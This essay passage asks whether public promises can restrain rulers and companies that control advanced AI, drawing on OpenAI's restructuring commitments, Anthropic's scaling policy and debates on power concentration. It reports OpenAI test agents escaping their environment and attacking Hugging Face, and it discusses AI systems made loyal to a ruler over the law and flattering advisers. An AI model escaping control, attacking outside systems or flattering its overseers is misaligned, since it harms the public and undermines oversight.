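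OpenAI is also wary of having models judge their users' aims. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious objection to a general ban on models writing political justifications. Opposition parties, judges and honest ministers also need help with their arguments, and a company that decided which of them deserved it would itself have a good deal of political power.

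A general ban might also defeat its purpose if Elster is right, because a ruler has to state a principle before anyone can hold him to it. A narrower rule would let the adviser write the justification but not help the ruler escape it. The adviser would refuse to invent facts and would tell the ruler when a new argument contradicted an old one. Lawyers in many countries work under a similar restriction, since they may argue a client's case but may not knowingly lie to the court. In the example, the ruler would still get P and the policy worth 70, but not a bogus reason for breaking P later. The rule would do less about a principle that suits him too well, because such a principle may be honest.

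Musi and colleagues go further and propose AI systems that argue with their users. Their prototype has four characters, called parrots. One questions the user's starting assumptions, one rebuts the user's arguments, one offers alternatives and one points out fallacies. They tried it on three models but did not measure whether it improved anyone's reasoning. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that such a system would help most before the ruler had made up his mind, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that he would switch it off.

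Any such rule can only use the information the adviser receives. A minister who wants to weaken the courts can ask for a history of judicial delays one day, a comparison with other countries the next, and finally a speech about efficiency. None of these requests has to look like an attempt to take power, and an honest reformer might make all three. The minister can also change advisers. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models and not necessarily to specialised ones. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough expertise can retrain it. A refusal could still help if it made the minister use a worse adviser, or if it left a record that a court could later read.

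## Could public words bind someone who controls advanced AI?

A minister who uses a company's AI model still depends on that company and on the officials who carry out his orders. A controller, meaning a person or small group with lasting command over very capable AI systems, might depend on neither. Nobody is in that position yet, but the companies that build the most capable systems are closest to it. They have made enough public promises that others can check whether anyone has made them keep those promises.

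### OpenAI's promise to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2024, news emerged of a planned restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI's business.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened the review in October 2024. Under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised recapitalization plan,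 on certain conditions.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out commitments that bind OpenAI. OpenAI's new for-profit company has the same mission as the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

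OpenAI's mission would have been hard to enforce by itself, since the company could present almost any business decision as good for humanity. But OpenAI didn't want the attorneys general to fight its restructuring, and they used that leverage to obtain rules that outsiders could check.

OpenAI has kept the rules that are easiest to check. One required it to appoint, within a year, a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, complained in a September update that nobody had yet been appointed. OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* that campaigners published a year after the deal. The other nine directors sit on both boards. The safety committee has also used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified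 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance, though the dates and reasons are not public.

It is much harder to tell whether directors think only of the mission than to look up who sits on a board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain report that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the tests resumed three days later. It is not public whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs, and critics cannot look up whether a director was worrying about profits.

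OpenAI has also written two versions of its safety promises. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits it to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities, and covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to comply with SB 53, a California law that can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the second document leaves out the promise to stop and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases. This fits the earlier example of the ruler, who looks for a looser principle if he can foresee when a strict one will hurt him. A more innocent explanation is that lawyers usually advise companies to promise regulators no more than the law requires. OpenAI did, however, pause some of its training when its Astra model approached critical capability in hacking.

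### Two lawsuits over OpenAI's words

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its founding mission. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit for suing was three years, and neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

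Time limits on lawsuits favour an organisation that abandons a principle gradually. Donors may not sue over the first small departure because it looks harmless, and by the time the pattern is obvious, a court may decide they should have noticed earlier. Musk was also an awkward person to defend the mission, since he owns a competing AI company. Still, the trial made people answer questions under oath. It produced Kolter's testimony about the two delays and evidence that Altman and other OpenAI leaders owned shares in companies that did business with OpenAI.

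California is a stronger opponent. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants financial penalties and a court order.

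In its complaint, California also argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this attack because it had been warning about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A group of nonprofits that sued several leading AI companies the same month likewise cites warnings by the companies' leaders. Both cases are at an early stage.

A warning is evidence that the speaker knew about a danger, even though it is not a promise. If the plaintiffs win, other companies may say less about the risks of their products, which would leave the public worse informed. Silence would not protect them completely, because California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that concerns the danger itself. A company has less to gain by keeping quiet when its legal duty does not depend on what it has said.

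### Promises that nobody could enforce

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about AI safety. Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues later scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. For the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, so a zero does not prove that it broke its promise, but it does mean that the public could not tell whether it had. The White House could embarrass a company or deny it favours, but the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

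Governments still like this approach. Duball reported in October 2026 that companies were beginning to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, even as official investigations of them increased (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023, when it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025, shortly before it applied stricter security to a new model, it narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by insiders. In the third version of the policy, in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while others carried on would not make the world safer.

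That argument may be correct, and Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy. But it could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when pausing becomes expensive. Employees, customers and investors could have punished the company by leaving, but there is little sign that many did. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes an important change to its safety framework must now publish a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

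These cases mostly fit the earlier history. Companies made concessions to attorneys general who could obstruct a deal they wanted, but they could revise or neglect a promise when no one with that kind of power held them to it. AI companies do still need courts to enforce their contracts, investors to pay for their computers and skilled people to work for them.

### When a ruler no longer needs willing people

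The researcher Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this dependence could end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she says that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs a great many people to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the project can be. She expects AI to remove this limit, so that a small group could do things most people find abhorrent.

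80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to persuade those people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but would not have to persuade AI workers trained to obey.

Elster's mechanism has probably depended largely on this persuasion. An officer who orders soldiers to clear a square usually has to tell them why, and the protesters will soon hear the same explanation and can dispute it. Officials who receive an unlawful order can stall, resign or talk to a journalist. Hadshar describes a head of state who has the AI systems in government and the army trained to be loyal to him instead of the law. When he later cancels an election, many of the officials who might have objected have already lost their jobs to AI systems, which carry out the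 order.

Workers would lose their leverage in a similar way. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content, because such people work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, that reason would disappear. Strikes and uprisings would also have little effect, since people would have neither labour to withhold nor enough force to threaten the government.

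In the earlier example, a ruler gave up an indefensible policy worth 100 because it would bring a sanction of 80, and chose a defensible one worth 70. Suppose the sanction consists of 35 from soldiers and officials who refuse to help, 20 from workers and taxpayers, 15 from foreign governments and 10 from his own discomfort. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials, the sanction falls to 45. The indefensible policy is then worth 55, so he still chooses the defensible one. If AI also replaces the workers and the tax revenue, the sanction falls to 25, and he chooses the indefensible policy because it is now worth 75.

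On these invented figures, the restraint survives the first, larger loss and disappears with the second. Citizens who saw a ruler still behaving well after automating his army might therefore wrongly conclude that automation was harmless. He might not change how he talked, either. Stalin's constitution did little to restrain him, and an AI could quickly write a better one. Hadshar expects that elections might continue in such a country, but that small groups would decide who could stand and what the government did.

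None of this is certain. Hadshar would not expect extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Competition between developers could give many people access to similar systems, and most of today's powerful people would lose out if one group took over, so they have reason to resist. A ruler may not trust an AI army, which could have been sabotaged or could have its own aims. As long as people maintain the power stations and chip factories, they can also withhold that work.

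A promise made while a ruler still needs soldiers and taxpayers can give them a reason to oppose him if he breaks it, but it will lose that force if he stops needing them. He would then have "no repercussions" to fear from going back on it, in the words of 80,000 Hours. While people can still refuse to help him, those who want such a promise to last need to turn it into something he cannot easily undo. They could insist that military AI systems follow the law instead of a person, that outside auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several countries host the computers that run them.

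### Other controllers and rival powers

If several people share control of advanced AI, each may still need the others' consent and so have to justify their actions to them. A member who broke an agreement might lose access to the systems. But the principle they agree on only has to be fair to the controllers themselves, much as the Athenians at Melos thought that justice applied between equals. For example, the rule "Every member of the council has an equal vote" is impartial between controllers but gives nothing to anyone else.

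People who share control of advanced AI might still improve one another's judgment. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that someone who takes power alone may end up surrounded by people who depend on him and do not dare to challenge his values. People of equal power can argue without that fear. Most of this benefit would come from increasing the number of powerful people from one to between ten and a hundred, or from bringing together groups with different outlooks.

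A larger number would also help because some moral insights may be so rare that a small group is unlikely to include anyone who holds them. If one person in 1,000 has such an insight, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is 1 per cent for a group of ten, about 10 per cent for a hundred and 63 per cent for a thousand. Forethought think the gains from this would continue up to roughly 10,000 people. When they also account for deals between people with different values, and the danger that somebody will be destructive, the best number in their models is between 10,000 and a million. They suspect that the true best number is higher still, because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

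The figures rest largely on guesses, as Forethought acknowledges. Its models also assume that powerful people differ from one another as much as two people chosen at random. Members of a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, and ten officials from the same administration may have only a slightly wider range of views than one official. Having equals also wouldn't help a controller if each of them spent his time with his own friends and a flattering AI instead of with the others.

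A group that argues well may arrive at better values, but arguing well doesn't restrain it. If its values don't improve, people outside the group have no way to make it behave.

Competition with a rival power can sometimes make a government live up to its words, even when the people who benefit have little power over it. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against racially segregated schools, arguing among other things that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, so Soviet propaganda about segregation could hurt it even though the Soviet Union did not care much about Black American schoolchildren. Someone who controlled advanced AI and did not need other countries' goodwill could ignore such propaganda.

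Rivalry can also make rulers crueller, because rulers who fear losing have a reason to spend resources on weapons instead of on making ordinary people comfortable. But if one power defeated all the others, it would no longer have even the imperfect audience that its rivals provided.

### Admiration and posterity

A controller who needed nothing else from people might still want their admiration. Most people would presumably rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy. With very capable AI, making everyone rich might cost a ruler almost nothing, and he could then earn a good reputation by actually helping people.

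He could also get admiration without deserving it. He could control the news and the schools, spend time only with people who liked him, or have his AI work out how to make the public love him. An audience restrains a speaker only if it can withhold what he wants. A ruler who insisted on sincere admiration would have to leave people free to despise him, and it is hard to predict how many rulers would take that risk once they no longer had to.

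Future generations are even easier to manage, because they learn about a ruler from records that he can alter. In August 1908, before Belgium took over the Congo, Leopold had the archives of the Congo Free State burned, which took eight days. He evidently cared what people would think of him, but this led him to destroy evidence rather than help the Congolese. He still failed to erase the record, because missionaries, consuls and shipping clerks had kept their own. A controller whose AI systems handled nearly all communication might erase it more thoroughly.

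### Would secure power and an honest adviser make people better?

That leaves the controller's opinion of himself, which two writers on AI safety debated online in 2026. Both would prefer that nobody build AI powerful enough to put one person in charge, or else that its makers give it good values of its own instead of making it obedient. They disagreed about what would happen if somebody did end up in charge of an obedient one.

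The more optimistic writer argued that rulers have mostly done terrible things because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A king who loses his throne may also lose his life, so he crushes anyone who might threaten him. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been expensive. In 1959 a Soviet official promised to triple his region's meat production in a year, and ruined its farms by slaughtering too many animals. Someone with secure power and a superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, could be generous at almost no cost, and could always find out the truth. Since most people wish others more good than harm, the writer expected such a person to improve over the decades, and put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 per cent or more. He stressed that he was very uncertain, and that a sadist with such power would be catastrophic.

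An honest AI adviser is central to this argument. It would remember everything the ruler had said and could point out when he contradicted himself. When he heard critics call him a tyrant, he would probably ask it whether they were right. He could order it to flatter him, but he would know he had given the order, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing.

In Konow's model, people who find it hard to fool themselves take only their fair share. If a ruler is bothered by falling short of his own principles, an adviser who kept reminding him of them could have a similar effect.

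The adviser's memory would be useless if the ruler felt no embarrassment at breaking his principle. In the ruler's example, breaking principle P was worth 50 to him. The adviser is certain to notice, but suppose everyone else is powerless and the ruler's embarrassment reduces that gain by only 10. He is still 40 better off breaking P.

The other writer replied that how a ruler treats people depends mostly on how much power he has over them. Leopold governed Belgians fairly well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. People aren't safe just because a ruler has no use for their labour, either. The early United States did not need Native Americans to work for it, but it still took their land. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. The writer also doubted that a ruler would accept an honest adviser, and mentioned the US government's demand that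 Anthropic stop restricting how officials could use its models. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and an AI that agreed with everything a ruler said might let him lose touch with reality.

Commenters on the debate added that comfort may not lead to moral progress. People often question their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never do so. One commenter imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old who never faced a difficulty without asking for one. Another suspected that a ruler who thought himself good would make life miserable for people he disapproved of, call this an incentive, and ask his AI to word it so that he felt comfortable.

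The optimist is right that generosity would require little sacrifice, and this may be the best reason for hope, since people who are reluctant to make sacrifices may still give a lot when they lose nothing by it. But this restraint would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which would protect people only until they had something he really wanted, or wanted to live in a way he disliked. Leopold is a difficult case for both writers, because he wanted the Congo's rubber, as the optimist pointed out, but was already rich and in no danger when he set out to get it.

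The experiments described earlier mostly support the pessimist. People lowered their idea of a fair gift when the other player had no say, but kept to it when he could refuse. These were small games that lasted minutes, so they cannot show how centuries of safety would affect anyone. The evidence about flattery is more relevant. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted flattering models more, and nobody had to tell the models to flatter them. The optimist expects this problem to fade because a system clever enough to run a country must be able to tell truth from wishful thinking, but an AI could know the truth and still tell the ruler something nicer if its training rewarded that.

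An AI adviser could more reliably restrain someone who controls advanced AI if he could not retrain or replace it. Its developers might build it to keep a public record of his promises, or to refuse orders that broke them. But then he would not have full command of his AI systems, and anyone who could change the adviser would share control. Relying on such an adviser therefore means hoping that nobody becomes a sole controller.

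### Holding on to a bad principle

Someone who controls advanced AI might abandon the principles he professes, but he might also keep a bad one because he had professed it in public. Madison thought secrecy had spared the delegates to the Constitutional Convention this second danger.

Suppose a group of controllers announces that AI systems have no interests that anyone needs to consider. The principle suits them because they rely on AI labour, and most of the public agrees with it at the time. Twenty years later, strong evidence emerges that some of these systems can suffer. By then the controllers have defended the principle in hundreds of speeches and, like the debaters who came to believe the side they were assigned, have probably come to believe it themselves. Admitting the mistake would mean admitting to a great wrong. They may also have trained the AI systems that run their government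 to uphold the principle.

80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Those societies changed partly because rulers died and their successors had made different promises. A government run by AI could keep following a dead ruler's values indefinitely.

The optimist in the debate thought that a secure ruler was unlikely to bind himself in this way, since he would give up his freedom to change his mind. That seems plausible for one person, but less so for a group whose members distrust one another. Each might fear that reopening any part of their founding agreement would let the others reopen the part that protects him, so they could all keep a principle that none of them still believed. The adviser's memory would then do harm, because any member who had second thoughts would hear his old speeches quoted back at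 him.

Controllers could reduce this danger by committing to a procedure for changing their principles as well as to the principles themselves. OpenAI's agreement with California requires notice before a change of mission, and SB 53 requires a published reason for changes to a safety framework. Both rules allow changes but give other people time to ask about them.

Those people would still have to distinguish an honest change of mind from a convenient one. They could look at who gains, as Elster's listeners do when a principle fits the speaker's interest too neatly. Controllers who decided that AI systems had interests, and gave up some of the systems' labour as a result, would deserve more trust than a company that discovers a flaw in its promise to pause just as pausing becomes expensive. The company may still be right, but it should have to meet a higher standard of proof, and somebody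 outside the company has to be able to say when it has not met that standard.
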